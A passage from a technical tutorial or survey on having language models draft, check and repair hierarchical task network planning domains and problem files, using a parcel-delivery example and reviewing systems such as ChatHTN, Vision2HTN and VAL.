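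A builder can check the operators before writing any methods by giving them to a classical planner with the goal at(pkg, officeB). The shortest correct plan has nine actions. If the planner returns a three-action plan (load, drive, unload) in which the truck drives straight from one city to the other, the drive operator lacks its same-city condition. Once methods exist, they can hide this mistake. The truck-ready method has its own same-city condition, so an HTN planner using it would never make the illegal journey, and the fault could go unnoticed until someone wrote a method without that condition.

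Quantities such as fuel and weight deserve a separate review. *Leveraging LLMs for HTN domain model generation via prompt engineering* (2024), an earlier Stuttgart thesis, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o write domain models for four domains and found difficulties with plans that need arithmetic and physical reasoning. Those language models are old, and newer ones may do better. The check still takes little effort, since an expert can work out by hand how much fuel one flight should use.

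### Naming the compound tasks and what each must achieve

Before anyone drafts a method, each compound task needs a name, parameters and a statement of what should be true before and after it. The parcel company has three:

| Compound task | True before | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| transportPackage(p, s, d) | p is at s | p is at d |
| truckTransport(p, s, d) | p is at s; s and d are in the same city | p is at d |
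| planeTransport(p, s, d) | p is at s; s and d are airports | p is at d |

Standard HDDL has no place for the effects in the last column, but a builder can keep them in a separate file and use them later in tests and verifier tasks. Writing the effects first also settles where one task ends and the next begins. In the transport library, the plane journey ends with the package on the ground at the second airport. Another library could end it with the package still on board and make unloading a separate subtask of by-air. Either division works, but if a library mixes them, its methods will unload the package twice or not at all.

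Language models can struggle to choose the compound tasks for a library. La and colleagues ran Vision2HTN with and without a list of compound tasks that people had chosen in advance. The list made little difference to success in Blocksworld, but in Overcooked it led to significantly higher success on the basic and intermediate problems. They conclude that a given list helps most in complex domains, where the hierarchy is harder to infer from demonstrations. For most companies, writing the list is a small job for an expert, who can name twenty tasks far more quickly than write the methods for them.

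The number of tasks and methods in a library is a poor predictor of its quality. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the fewest tasks and methods in Overcooked and had the best results there. In Blocksworld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the most methods and clearly outperformed GPT 5.4.

### Drafting the methods

*Learning Hierarchical Task Knowledge for Planning* (Langley, 2025) divides learning HTN methods into three subproblems: identifying the hierarchical structure, unifying the method heads and finding the conditions. A method's head is the compound task that the method splits. Unifying heads means recognising that two procedures do the same task and giving them the same name and parameters, so that the planner can choose between them. The three subproblems also work as a checklist for methods drafted by a language model.

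La and colleagues inspected the 63 Overcooked libraries that solved no problems. In 30 of them, at least one primitive action appeared in no method. The most common omission was putting an item down on a table, which the cooks must do to pass things to each other. Some libraries left out cooking. The language models omitted these actions even though the PDDL file they were given listed all of them.

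A method drafted from one example may work only for that example. *Generalized Task Learning for Robots* (Alexander, 2025) addresses this in household tasks such as rinsing a mug and placing it in a coffee maker. A language model first turns the written instructions into formal commands. The system then builds methods from demonstrations, groups similar ones and replaces specific objects with variables, so that a method for a mug can also serve for a cup. The dissertation doesn't claim state-of-the-art results, and it discusses the difficulty of generating entire HDDL files. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025), the successor to ChatHTN, generalises in a similar way during planning by turning ChatGPT's answer for one case into a method for others.

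The language model may give a method the wrong conditions. If a condition is too strict, the planner may find no plan for a case that the library should cover. If it is too loose, the planner may return a valid but absurd plan. Suppose the draft of by-air leaves out the condition that the two addresses are in different cities, and a package needs to go across town. The planner tries by-air first and chooses the same airport for departure and arrival. In the resulting plan, a truck takes the package to the airport, a plane flies it from that airport to the same airport, and the truck carries it back into town. The plan has nine actions when three would do, but every action's preconditions hold, so the planner reports no error.

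Asking for one task's methods at a time makes these mistakes easier to find. The prompt can contain the operators, the list of compound tasks with their effects, and the situations that the methods must cover. For truckTransport, the situations are a truck at the package's location, a truck elsewhere in the city, and a package that has already arrived. The reviewer then checks perhaps three short methods against these three situations. Vision2HTN also prompts the language model to explain its reasons in comments. These can help a reviewer find a misunderstanding, though a persuasive comment is not evidence that the method is correct.

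### Parsing and loading

A parser checks that the file follows the rules of the language, for example that every bracket closes and every method refers to a declared task. The planner may find other inconsistencies when it loads the file. Both checks are quick and automatic, so it makes sense to run them after each step.

Vision2HTN checks each draft with two parsers. When either finds an error, the system sends the file and the error messages to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an instruction to correct the syntax and preserve the structure, then checks again. The researchers generated 144 libraries for each domain. All 144 for Blocksworld and 141 for Overcooked appear in the comparisons of success rates, which suggests that almost every draft eventually passed the parsers. In L2HP, 1.3% of the HDDL attempts parsed. Vision2HTN also had newer language models and a ready-made PDDL domain as well as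 the repair loop, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each.

The repair loop mostly fixed typing mistakes and minor syntax errors and did little to improve the tasks and methods themselves. The 63 useless Overcooked libraries had also passed the parsers.

Like SHOP's files, libraries written in Python can load even if a method names an undefined task. The builder therefore needs a test problem for every method, or a separate program that runs each method and checks the task names.

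Authors who connect a planner to real software also have to specify how values pass from one call to the next. Jacopin and Takahashi (2026), in *Multi-Pass LLM Compilation for HTN Domain Authoring*, describe htn-creator, a set of instructions that leads a language model through this work in three passes:

1. Structure, which concerns the actions and how tasks break down into them.
2. Data flow, which concerns the values that one action passes to another.
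3. Binding, which connects each action to a tool on a particular server.

The output of each pass must meet predefined checks before the next pass begins. For a parcel company, the structure pass might produce "register the parcel, then print its label". The data-flow pass would record that the label needs the tracking number from the registration, and the binding pass would name the tool for each step.

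Data flow is separated because of placeholders, which stand for values not yet known, such as that tracking number. A placeholder looks like ordinary text in the Python file, but when the plan runs, other software replaces it with the result of an earlier call. Jacopin and Takahashi found that a single prompt mixes up structure and data flow, especially around these placeholders.

A test on one laboratory-robot project compared versions of htn-creator with unaided prompting, with three runs per configuration. With the second version, Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku both passed every check of output quality, compared with a pass rate of about 48% without htn-creator. The runs with htn-creator also used fewer tokens (the units of text that language models process). Haiku followed the passes less consistently than Sonnet, but its final output was as good. The gain is large, but results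 from one project may not carry over to others. The test also measured the quality of the files, so it does not show that an expert would approve the procedure they contain.

### A plane leg without its unload

Suppose the operators and the list of tasks are correct, and the language model drafts this method for the flight:

```
(:method plane-ready
  :parameters (?p - package ?a - plane ?s ?d - location)
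  :task (planeTransport ?p ?s ?d)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?s) (at ?a ?s)
                     (airport ?s) (airport ?d))
  :ordered-subtasks (and
    (load ?a ?p ?s)
    (fly ?a ?s ?d)))
```

The method is missing its unload step, but the syntax is valid, every name is declared, and the types match, so the parser accepts the file and the planner loads it. A repair loop that responds only to error messages therefore never starts.

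A program could also list the operators that appear in no method, as La and colleagues did by inspection for their failed libraries. Here the program would find nothing, because truck-ready uses the same unload operator. If the company had defined separate operators for trucks and planes, unload-plane would appear on the list.

The next check is to run the planner on a small problem. The obvious problem for this method starts with the package and the plane at airportA and has one initial task, planeTransport(pkg, airportA, airportB). The planner returns a two-action plan, load and fly, which leaves the package inside the plane at airportB. As with the forgotten truck unload, the test fails only if the problem file includes a goal formula, here at(pkg, airportB).

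A complete delivery from officeA to officeB also fails, even without a goal formula. After the flight, the planner reaches truckTransport(pkg, airportB, officeB), whose method requires the package to be at airportB. The package is still in the plane, so no method applies. Because the search stops at the truck journey, a builder who reads the trace could easily change the wrong method, perhaps by loosening the truck's conditions.

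The effect written down for planeTransport gives a better location. From it, the builder can write a verifier task and add it to the end of the method's subtasks:

```
(:action verify-planeTransport
  :parameters (?p - package ?d - location)
  :precondition (at ?p ?d)
  :effect ())
```

Now the search stops inside planeTransport, immediately after the flight.

| Check | Outcome for the faulty method |
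|---|---|
| Parser and loading | Accepted |
| Search for unused operators | Nothing found, because truck-ready uses unload |
| Flight alone, no goal formula | Two-action plan, no error |
| Flight alone, with goal formula | No plan |
| Full delivery | No plan; the search stops at the last truck journey |
| Full delivery, with verifier task | No plan; the search stops at the end of the flight |

The correction is to add one line, (unload ?a ?p ?d), after fly. A language model can often supply it if the prompt includes the failed effect. Lutalo and Bercher automate a similar repair by giving a language model a plan that the corrected methods must allow and having it insert the missing actions.

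These checks depend on the stated effect being right. Suppose the language model had also written the effects and had given planeTransport the effect "p is no longer at s". Loading the package is enough to make that true, so the verifier task would pass, and the test of the flight alone would again return two actions. An expert who knows nothing about HDDL could still have caught the error in the earlier table of tasks, where the entry for the flight would have been "p is no longer at s" instead of "p is at d".

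## Translating a request into tasks the planner can use

Once the parcel company has a tested domain model, each new delivery needs only a problem instance. A language model translates a customer's request, such as "the parcel should be in B by noon", into this instance. The language model can't change the operators or methods, so every plan will still be a legal sequence of loads, drives and flights, but the plan may move the wrong parcel, go to the wrong address or do things in the wrong order.

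### The four parts of a problem instance

The translation has to supply objects, an initial state, initial tasks and any ordering constraints between those tasks. The file below specifies a problem in which a vase and a box of books must be sent from officeA to officeB, the vase first. It relies on the fuller library from the earlier interleaving example, whose methods fetch a vehicle that isn't already in place.

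```
(define (problem two-parcels)
  (:domain transport)
  (:objects vase books - package
            truckA truckB - truck
            plane1 - plane
            officeA airportA officeB airportB - location)
  (:htn :subtasks (and
          (t1 (transportPackage vase officeA officeB))
          (t2 (transportPackage books officeA officeB)))
        :ordering (and (< t1 t2)))
  (:init (at vase officeA) (at books officeA)
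         (at truckA officeA) (at plane1 airportA)
         (at truckB airportB)
         (airport airportA) (airport airportB)
         (same-city officeA airportA) (same-city airportA officeA)
         (same-city officeB airportB) (same-city airportB officeB)))
```

The plane is now called plane1 so that its name doesn't clash with the type plane. The ordering section uses the labels t1 and t2 to identify the tasks. *A Beacon Based Solution for Autonomous UUVs GNSS-Denied Stealthy Navigation* (2026) explains that a task's name and arguments would not be enough, because the same task can occur more than once in a network.

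The customer's sentence contains very little of the information in this file. In their roadmap, Puerta-Merino and colleagues distinguish translation, where the language model only restructures information it has been given, from generation, where it infers what is missing. The language model would have to guess a truck's position, which the company's tracking system already records. A program can therefore write the objects and initial state from company records, so the language model only has to choose the tasks, their arguments and their order. This also prevents a common kind of error, in which the language model omits a fact the planner needs. If it omitted (at truckB airportB), the planner would treat that fact as false and couldn't complete the delivery.

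### Recasting a goal as a task

"The parcel should be in B" describes a desired state. Rizzo and colleagues call this a declarative goal, as opposed to a procedural goal, which names something to do. An HTN planner starts from procedural goals, so if the file contains only the formula at(pkg, officeB) and no initial tasks, the planner has nothing to split.

Annotated tasks make the conversion partly mechanical. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (2026) attaches preconditions and effects to a similar task, transferPackage, so that a program can reason about compound tasks. For the parcel company, the program can look for tasks whose effects include the goal. All three compound tasks end with p at d, so it sets p to pkg and d to officeB, and reads the starting place, officeA, from the current state. It then tests the preconditions. The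 task truckTransport requires both places to be in one city, and planeTransport requires two airports, so only transportPackage(pkg, officeA, officeB) remains. The goal formula should stay in the file so that the planner also tests the result.

If the parcel is already at officeB, the goal is true and nothing needs to be done. The task transportPackage(pkg, officeB, officeB) would still fail with the original four methods, because no truck is at officeB. A program should therefore test the goal against the current state before creating a task. Rizzo and colleagues build a similar test into their agent, which drops a goal if it comes true before the plan is finished.

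The library cannot represent "by noon" because its actions have no durations. The underwater-vehicle project cited above first wrote its problem without time in HDDL, then added time constraints in the later HDDL 2.1. Rizzo and colleagues instead store a deadline with each goal, and their agent notes during execution if it has passed. This detects a late parcel but does not help the planner avoid one. A company with a single route could add up typical journey times for the finished plan and warn the customer if the total runs past noon. The worst outcome is that the translation silently drops the deadline, because the plan will still look complete.

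Some systems give the planner a goal state instead of converting the request into tasks. *OceanPlan* (Yang, Zhang and Hou, 2024) lets a person direct an underwater vehicle with commands such as "Search the aborted warship". A vision-language model describes what the vehicle's camera shows. A language model scores each description by how likely it is to lead to completing the command, then turns the best one into initial and goal facts. When the warship was in view, the goal was (reported warship). Reporting requires photographs, and taking photographs requires the vehicle to be close, so the planner returned three actions: approach, capture and report.

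The researchers tested OceanPlan in a simulator on two search missions, with ten runs for each comparison. Without the language model, the vehicle explored at random and took about three times as long on one mission and twice as long on the other. Without the symbolic planner, the language model produced invalid plans in six of ten runs on the first mission and seven of ten on the second. The language model was given the list of actions in those runs but not their preconditions or effects, so some of the failures may be due to that missing information rather than the lack of a planner.

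### When no task fits

Suppose the customer writes "insure the parcel and send it to B", and the library has no task for insurance. If the language model invents a task called insureParcel, the HDDL parser rejects the file because that task isn't declared. If the model picks the nearest existing task, the file is valid, but the customer gets a service they didn't ask for. The prompt should therefore list the available tasks with their effects and allow the answer "none of these". A program can then tell the customer that the company doesn't offer the service, or pass the task to a gap-filling planner, which the next section covers.

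Another option is to have the person explain the missing step. Lawley and MacLellan (2023), in *VAL*, built a dialogue system that does this. Its name stands for Verbal Apprentice Learner, and it has no connection with the plan validator of the same name. It uses a language model for several small jobs inside an ordinary program:

1. Split the instruction into single steps in time order, and replace pronouns with the things they refer to.
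2. For each step, choose a known action with the same meaning, or none.
3. Choose the objects that the action applies to.
4. Turn the choice back into an English sentence and compare it with the original step.
5. If no action fits or the sentences differ in meaning, ask the user "How do I…?" and treat the answer as a new instruction.

The questions continue until every step is defined in terms of known actions. The fourth step catches close but wrong matches, such as pairing "get an onion" with a command to move to an onion.

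Twelve people taught VAL to make onion soup in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Nine got VAL through every stage, from picking up the onion to delivering the soup. Two got the soup cooked but not served, and one completed no stage. Two of the three incomplete sessions ended early because the software crashed. Users approved 93% of VAL's divisions into steps and 88% of its choices of objects. They approved 82% of its matches to known actions when it used GPT-3.5, and 97% when it used GPT-4.

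During the study, users confirmed or corrected VAL's choices, which many found tedious. Lawley and MacLellan later calculated that the back-translation in the fourth step could have removed about 80% of the confirmations for matched actions while adding hardly any errors. Ten of the twelve participants also used the undo button, a median of six times. These results are encouraging for 2023 language models, but every participant had a lot of programming experience and VAL handled only about ten actions. Lawley and MacLellan expect more matching errors as the number of actions grows, which matters for a company with hundreds of tasks.

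The answers to VAL's questions can also change the method library, as well as the problem instance. If a clerk explains that insuring a parcel means filling in a form and then charging a fee, the explanation becomes a new method. The study tested only methods without conditions, so the planner could insure a parcel that the insurer excludes. New methods of this kind need the same review as any other addition to the library.

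### One request, two plans

A request can also fit the library in more than one way. For example, a customer with a vase and a box of books at officeA writes "send the parcels to B, the fragile one first". The company's records show which parcel is fragile and which office in city B the customer uses, so only the meaning of "first" is unclear.

In one reading, the vase must arrive before the books leave. The file shown earlier expresses this, because the constraint t1 < t2 puts every action of the first task before any action of the second. In another reading, the parcels may travel together as long as staff handle the vase first. An ordering constraint between two transportPackage tasks can't express that, since it always separates the journeys. If the library also has a task transportPair(p, q, s, d), which moves two packages in the same vehicles and loads and unloads p before q, that task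 can express the second reading, with the vase as p.

| | Vase arrives before the books leave | Parcels travel together, vase handled first |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tasks | transportPackage(vase, officeA, officeB), then transportPackage(books, officeA, officeB) | transportPair(vase, books, officeA, officeB) |
| Length of plan | 21 actions | 15 actions |
| Flights | 3 | 1 |
| Vase arrives with | Action 9 | Action 14 |
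| Books arrive with | Action 21 | Action 15 |

The plans are the same lengths as those in the earlier interleaving example. In the second plan the vase arrives only slightly later, because the five extra actions before its arrival all load or unload the books. Each plan is correct for its own problem file, so checking the plans cannot show which one the customer wanted.

Without knowing anything about planning, the customer can decide between the two translations by answering the question, "Can both parcels travel together, or must the fragile one arrive before the other leaves?" A third translation, which lists both transportPackage tasks with no ordering, may also produce a 15-action plan, but the planner could then handle the books first.

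Complaints about VAL's confirmations suggest that asking about every uncertainty would annoy customers. A program could instead have the language model write several plausible translations, run the planner on each, and ask the customer only if the plans differ in cost, arrival order or destination. If truckA is the only truck in the city, for example, the program wouldn't need to ask whether the customer meant truckA or any truck, because the plan would be the same.

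### Writing the order as a logical formula

Another way to handle order is to translate the request into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. In linear temporal logic, ◇p means that p is true now or at some later time. The formula ◇(deliver(vase) ∧ ◇deliver(books)) requires a delivery of the vase followed by a delivery of the books. If a translator replaces the deliveries with the lasting facts at(vase, officeB) and at(books, officeB), plans in which the books arrive first also satisfy the formula, because both facts are true once the vase arrives.

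According to Puerta-Merino and colleagues, Luo, Xu and Liu (2023) were among the first to have a language model write a hierarchical model for a planner. Their method turned instructions into an HTN-like structure in ordinary language, then into temporal logic. Members of the same group developed the idea further in *NL2HLTL2PLAN* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which had GPT-4 break an instruction into a tree of subtasks and mark which siblings must come before others. A smaller language model, trained for the purpose, translated each group of siblings into a short formula. GPT-4 expanded the simplest subtasks into robot commands, and a conventional planner then divided the work among the robots.

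This tree is simpler than an HTN. Its tasks have no preconditions or effects, and it can order only tasks that share a parent. The language model also writes a new tree for each request, so the company would have no approved library of methods limiting how the work is done. Only the list of robot commands and the planner stay the same between requests.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on 600 scenarios in a household simulator, with instructions that contained one to four simple tasks for one, two or four robots. They compared it with SMART-LLM, in which a language model writes a program that divides and assigns the work. For one task and one robot, the new system succeeded in 92% of scenarios and SMART-LLM in 48%. For four tasks and four robots, the figures were 64% and 18%. The translation step succeeded for every single-task instruction and for 84% of the four-task ones. The other failures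 came from the planner, which sometimes exceeded its five-minute limit when there were more robots.

The errors resemble the parcel ambiguity. One instruction asked for bread in the oven and a pot in the pool, and added that a bowl could go to the desk at any time. GPT-4 treated the order of the first two sentences as a requirement, though the instruction didn't set one. Another formula should have allowed three tasks in any order but required all three at the same moment. Formula translation went wrong in about 3% of cases. If errors are independent, a request that needs ten formulas would have at least one wrong formula about a quarter of the time. The system had no step that checked the formulas or sent errors back to the language model.

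In *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023), the mission is given as a temporal-logic formula whose sub-tasks are written in ordinary language, so the language model has no influence on their order. The model plans one sub-task at a time and can report that it is uncertain, in which case the symbolic planner tries a different sub-task.

### An accepted file and a correct one

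The most detailed evidence on checking translations comes from classical planning. Rosa, Santos and colleagues gave language models a correct PDDL domain file and a description of one problem, and asked for the problem file (*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, workshop at the 2026 ICAPS planning conference). Each draft went through a parser, a check of its names and types against the domain file, a planner and the plan validator VAL. A language model acting as critic then compared the draft with the description. If any check failed, the first model received the errors and tried again, up to three attempts in all.

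The researchers call a file operationally successful if it passes all of these checks. They separately tested whether its objects, initial facts, goal and quantity to minimise or maximise matched those in a reference file written in advance, ignoring differences in object names. A company can run the checks on every request, but it can't make the comparison for a new request because no reference file exists. The table gives the percentages for prompts that included one worked example.

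| Problem set | GPT-4.1 mini: accepted / matches reference | GPT-5.5: accepted / matches reference | Claude Opus 4.7: accepted / matches reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium, three domains | 58 / 42 | 98 / 91 | 100 / 97 |
| AutoPlanBench, the same three domains | 75 / 71 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| AutoPlanBench, depots, logistics and satellites | 48 / 65 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 67 |
| Six domain variants with time or quantities | 73 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 22 |

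A file that differs from the reference may still be correct. On Planetarium, a more lenient test can show whether two files describe the same problem even if they list different facts. Without a worked example, 77% of Opus 4.7's files matched the reference, but all of them described the same problem as the reference. No such test was available for the last two rows, so their low figures include both real errors and harmless differences. One of the real errors was in a problem about a planetary rover, where GPT-4.1 mini left out the instruction to minimise recharging. This is the same kind of mistake as dropping "by noon", and the file still passed every check, including the critic.

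The critic was the weakest check. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 of its verdicts on GPT-4.1 mini's files and agreed with 13. Of the twelve files it accepted, three misrepresented the description, and of the twelve it rejected, eight were faithful. It wrongly rejected one file for describing a crate as both "clear" and resting on another crate, although "clear" only means that nothing is on top of it. Incorrect feedback like this may explain why repair lowered GPT-4.1 mini's share of matching files from 72% to 65% in the third problem set.

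The loop also accepts only files for which the planner finds a plan. That suits a benchmark where every problem has a solution, but it would reject a faithful translation of an impossible request. The newer language models reached near-perfect acceptance rates on descriptions that were mostly close to the final file in structure. Customers write less precisely, and the study did not let the models ask the user questions. The study did not cover HTN problems, so it gives no direct evidence on choosing initial tasks or their order.

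### Cheap checks before planning

Several checks cost little and find different errors.

| Check | Procedure | Error it finds | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types | Compare each argument with the task's declaration | A truck in the place of a package | Swapped addresses, since both are locations |
| Reachable objects | Confirm that the parcel has one current location, and that both cities have an airport and a truck | An address in a city without an airport | A reachable but wrong address |
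| Back-translation | Turn the finished file into an ordinary sentence | A missing deadline or swapped addresses, if someone compares the sentence with the request | A wrong position for a truck |
| User confirmation | Show the customer that sentence, with the arrival order and cost | The wrong reading of "first" | Anything the customer can't know or doesn't read |

The back-translation should come from a fixed template, because a language model that sees the original request may repeat it instead of describing the file. For the first reading of the parcel request, a template could produce "The vase will arrive at officeB before the books leave officeA." A customer who expected a single shipment would notice the difference.

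When a failed check triggers automatic repair, the repair step should be able to change the tasks and their order, but not the facts that came from the tracking system. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) describes a robot system that has a language model revise the problem file when planning fails, then plans again. If the parcel company did this on a day when its plane was in another city, the easiest revision would be to add the fact (at plane1 airportA). The planner would then return a valid plan for a flight that can't leave.

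## Filling missing methods while the planner runs

If the parcel company's library has no method for the flight, SHOP reports failure with the package still in city A. ChatHTN instead asks ChatGPT how to get the package to the other airport, checks the answer and continues planning. Users don't have to write the missing method, but they still have to write the operators and state what each compound task must achieve.

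### Stating what a task must achieve

ChatHTN checks ChatGPT's suggestions using annotated tasks, which are compound tasks with stated preconditions and effects. *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks from Plan Traces* (Hogg and Muñoz-Avila, 2007) used such tasks in HTN-MAKER, a program that learns methods from finished plans. An annotated task lists only the effects that define success. For example, planeTransport(p, s, d) lists the effect at(p, d) and can omit where the plane ends up.

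Hogg and Muñoz-Avila think these definitions take little work to write. *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences* (2019), which improves method libraries without a language model, argues that in many domains the definitions are hard to verify. Both points apply to ChatHTN. A definition such as "the package is at d" is easy to verify. But in one of ChatHTN's test domains, where a robot cleans a house, the planner also uses a rule that a house is clean if every room is clean. If that rule is wrong, the checks that use it can be wrong too.

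### The ChatHTN procedure

ChatHTN adds three things to the SHOP search procedure: a verifier task after every split, a query to ChatGPT when the methods fail, and a guard against endless loops. Without the guard, it looks like this:

```
seek(state, tasks, plan):
    if tasks is empty or the first task is primitive: do as SHOP does
    t = first task;  rest = the other tasks
    for each method m that applies to t in state:
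        result = seek(state, subtasks(m) + [verify(t)] + rest, plan)
        if result is not FAIL: return result
    steps = ask_language_model(t, state, actions)
    return seek(state, steps + [verify(t)] + rest, plan)
```

Here verify(t) is the verifier task for t, which the planner can carry out only if the effects of t hold. (The algorithm printed in the paper returns an empty plan when no tasks remain, which would throw away the actions collected so far. SHOP returns the collected plan, which is presumably what the paper intends here too.)

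The planner reaches the query if no method applies to t, or if every applicable method led to failure, even when a later task caused the failure. An impossible request can therefore trigger several queries before the planner returns failure, even though no methods are missing from the library.

Each query has two prompts. The first contains the operators as Python functions, the task with its preconditions and effects, the current state, a request for a step-by-step breakdown, and the instruction "Do not invent new operators." The second contains the same information, ChatGPT's answer, and a request to rewrite the steps as a list of only operator names and arguments, one per line. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues found that two smaller requests worked better than one large one. The prompts leave out the tasks still on the planner's list, so ChatGPT can't take them into account.

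### The missing plane leg

Suppose the company deletes plane-ready from its library and asks for transportPackage(pkg, officeA, officeB). The by-air method splits the task as before, and the first truck takes the package to airportA. The planner then reaches planeTransport(pkg, airportA, airportB) and finds no method for it. It queries ChatGPT, puts the returned actions at the front of its task list, and adds the verifier task after them. What happens next depends on ChatGPT's answer.

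| ChatGPT's answer | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| load the package, fly, unload the package | Carries out all three, passes the verifier task and plans the last truck journey with its own method |
| fly, load the package, unload the package | Fails at the second action, because the plane has left the package behind |
| load the package, fly | Carries out both, then fails at the verifier task, because the package is still in the plane |
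| unload another customer's parcel, load the package, fly, unload the package | Carries out all four and passes the verifier task; the other parcel stays in city A |

If ChatGPT gives a wrong answer for the plane leg, the planner backtracks to the first truck journey instead of immediately querying ChatGPT about the plane leg again. No other method applies to the truck journey, so the planner queries ChatGPT for a different way to make it, although nothing was wrong with the old one. If that also fails, it requests a single list of actions for the whole delivery.

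### The loop guard

ChatHTN's loop guard, which abandons a branch when the same task recurs in the same state, can lead to a ChatGPT query. Suppose the library has a method fetch-truck, which splits truckTransport(p, s, d) into get-to(t, s) and then truckTransport(p, s, d) again, but lacks the method truck-ready. Once the truck has arrived, fetch-truck still applies and get-to needs no action, so without the guard the planner would return to the same task in the same state forever. With the guard, the repeated task fails. The planner has no other method to try, so it queries ChatGPT for the missing load, drive and unload steps.

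The guard can also prevent a second query that might have produced a correct answer. After a bad answer about the flight, ChatGPT may suggest the same three truck actions that the planner had already used. The planner then reaches planeTransport in a state it has seen before and gives up on it without a new query. Its only remaining option is to ask ChatGPT about the whole delivery.

### Why the plans are sound

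Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that ChatHTN is sound. In their definition, this means that the effects of each initial task are true at the point where the plan finishes that task. The argument has three steps:

1. The planner adds an action to the plan only if its preconditions hold after all the earlier actions, so the whole plan is executable.
2. After the subtasks of every compound task comes a verifier task, which the planner can pass only if the compound task's effects hold.
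3. The planner returns a plan only when its list is empty, so it must have passed every verifier task.

None of these steps depends on where the subtasks came from. Wrong answers from ChatGPT can make the planner return fewer plans, but not unsound ones. The proof does depend on the initial state, the operators and the task effects. In ChatHTN, people write the operators and effects. An error in an operator, such as the missing deletion discussed earlier, can therefore produce a wrong plan that passes every check.

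The planner adds verifier tasks after its own methods as well as after ChatGPT's answers. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised that the planner's own methods needed checking. These hand-written methods gave correct plans when used alone, but some plans failed to achieve a task once ChatGPT had supplied even a few steps. A likely reason is that ChatGPT's steps can leave the world in a state that the methods' author did not foresee. By contrast, Hogg (2011), in *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks from Traces and Semantically Annotated Tasks*, used the same kind of check on methods learned from correct plans and recorded no failures in his experiments.

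### What the proof leaves out

The last row of the table above shows an unlisted side effect. The verifier task cannot detect it because the stated effect of planeTransport covers only one package, and the side effect is on another. A builder could add an effect for this case, such as "every other package on the plane is still on it", but would have to anticipate every possible kind of damage. With gap filling, the planner's behaviour is also no longer bounded, since it can return plans that no reviewed method contains.

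The proof also allows a later task to undo an earlier success. Hogg gives the example of a tower with A on B on C. A learned method first puts B on C, then calls a task for putting A on B. One method for that second task begins by taking B off C, so the tower ends up one block short. A verifier task for the whole tower catches this because its effects include B on C.

Separate initial tasks have no parent task to do this. Suppose the company sends the vase and then the books. The vase has arrived at officeB, and truck B, which is also there, has to go back to the airport for the books. The library has no method for fetching a truck, so ChatGPT supplies the actions and wrongly loads the vase before the truck leaves. The truck collects the books, returns to officeB and unloads only the books. Both deliveries passed their verifier tasks, but the plan ends with the vase in the truck. The builder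 can prevent this by repeating both verifier tasks at the end of the initial list, which has the same effect as a goal formula that names both parcels.

### Does the gap need a language model?

ChatHTN sends ChatGPT a starting state, a set of actions and the effects to achieve, which together are nearly a classical planning problem. A classical planner given the goal at(pkg, airportB) would find the load, fly and unload actions. A complete planner with enough time could also establish that no plan exists.

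Researchers tried this before language models were available. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe a 2011 system that calls a planner of this kind whenever it finds a gap in its hierarchy, then learns new methods from the result. They call it the closest earlier work to their own, but they do not compare the two approaches in their tests. A language model may be faster when the state is large, or may choose more sensibly among plans that all satisfy the stated effects. For a small gap such as the plane leg, the classical planner is worth trying first.

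### Tests with methods removed

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN on logistics, the household robot, and a search-and-rescue domain in which a drone finds survivors and takes them to a safe place. Each domain had one problem, chosen so that solving it required every kind of task. They removed one method at a time, then all the methods for one task at a time. GPT-4-turbo answered the queries. Because its answers varied from run to run, the planner had up to five attempts at each test.

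With the full library, ChatHTN solved each problem without querying the language model. When the researchers made the problems unsolvable, it returned no plan after four queries in logistics, three in the household domain and four in search and rescue. It eventually found a plan in every test with missing methods, and only five of these tests needed more than one attempt. Several needed no query because the missing method covered a case that did not arise, such as a package already at its destination.

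Four of the five difficult tests were in logistics. Without any method for transportPackage, the planner succeeded on the fourth attempt, and without one particular method for that task, it succeeded only on the fifth. In both tests ChatGPT had to produce the whole delivery plan in one answer. Removing the methods for the plane leg caused no trouble, since that leg needs only a few actions.

These tests support the claim that the checks work, because wrong answers never led to an accepted plan. They are much weaker evidence of reliability, since each domain had only one problem and a test counted as a success if any of five attempts produced a plan. The paper also describes a test with every method removed but gives no result for it. Tuning and testing cost about $30 per domain. GPT-4-turbo is now several generations old. Newer language models can solve many complete planning problems alone,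 so they would probably fail less often on the long answers.

### Turning one answer into a method

ChatHTN does not save the language model's answers, so if five packages need the plane leg, it may send the same query five times. In November 2025, Xu and Muñoz-Avila added a learner that turns each verified answer into a reusable method. A query takes several seconds, while applying a method takes a few hundred nanoseconds.

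Their main example comes from search and rescue. The task rescueSurvivor(Maria, Zulu) has the effect that Maria is at the safe haven, where Zulu is a place in the disaster area. ChatGPT answers with four actions: fly the drone from the haven to Zulu, pick Maria up, fly back, and drop her off. The planner runs them, and the verifier task passes. The learner must then work out when the same four steps would succeed again.

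It uses goal regression, which works backwards from the desired result. To regress a set of needed facts G through an action a, the learner removes the facts that a adds, then puts in the preconditions of a:

Reg(G, a) = (G \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a), provided that a deletes nothing in G.

If action *a* deletes a needed fact, no earlier state can make this step work, so the regression fails. Ruml's university lecture *Regression* gives the same rule. If *a* both deletes and adds a fact, that fact doesn't count as deleted, because the planner removes facts before it adds them.

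Suppose the drone can carry one person, can pick someone up only when it is empty and in the same place as them, and is empty again after dropping them off. The regression then runs as follows, from the last action to the first.

| Action | Facts needed before it |
|---|---|
| drop(drone, Maria, haven) | The drone is at the haven; Maria is in the drone |
| fly(drone, Zulu, haven) | The drone is at Zulu; Maria is in the drone |
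| pickUp(drone, Maria, Zulu) | The drone is at Zulu and empty; Maria is at Zulu |
| fly(drone, haven, Zulu) | The drone is at the haven and empty; Maria is at Zulu |

The last row gives the conditions for the whole sequence. The learner then replaces each object with a variable and stores the result:

```
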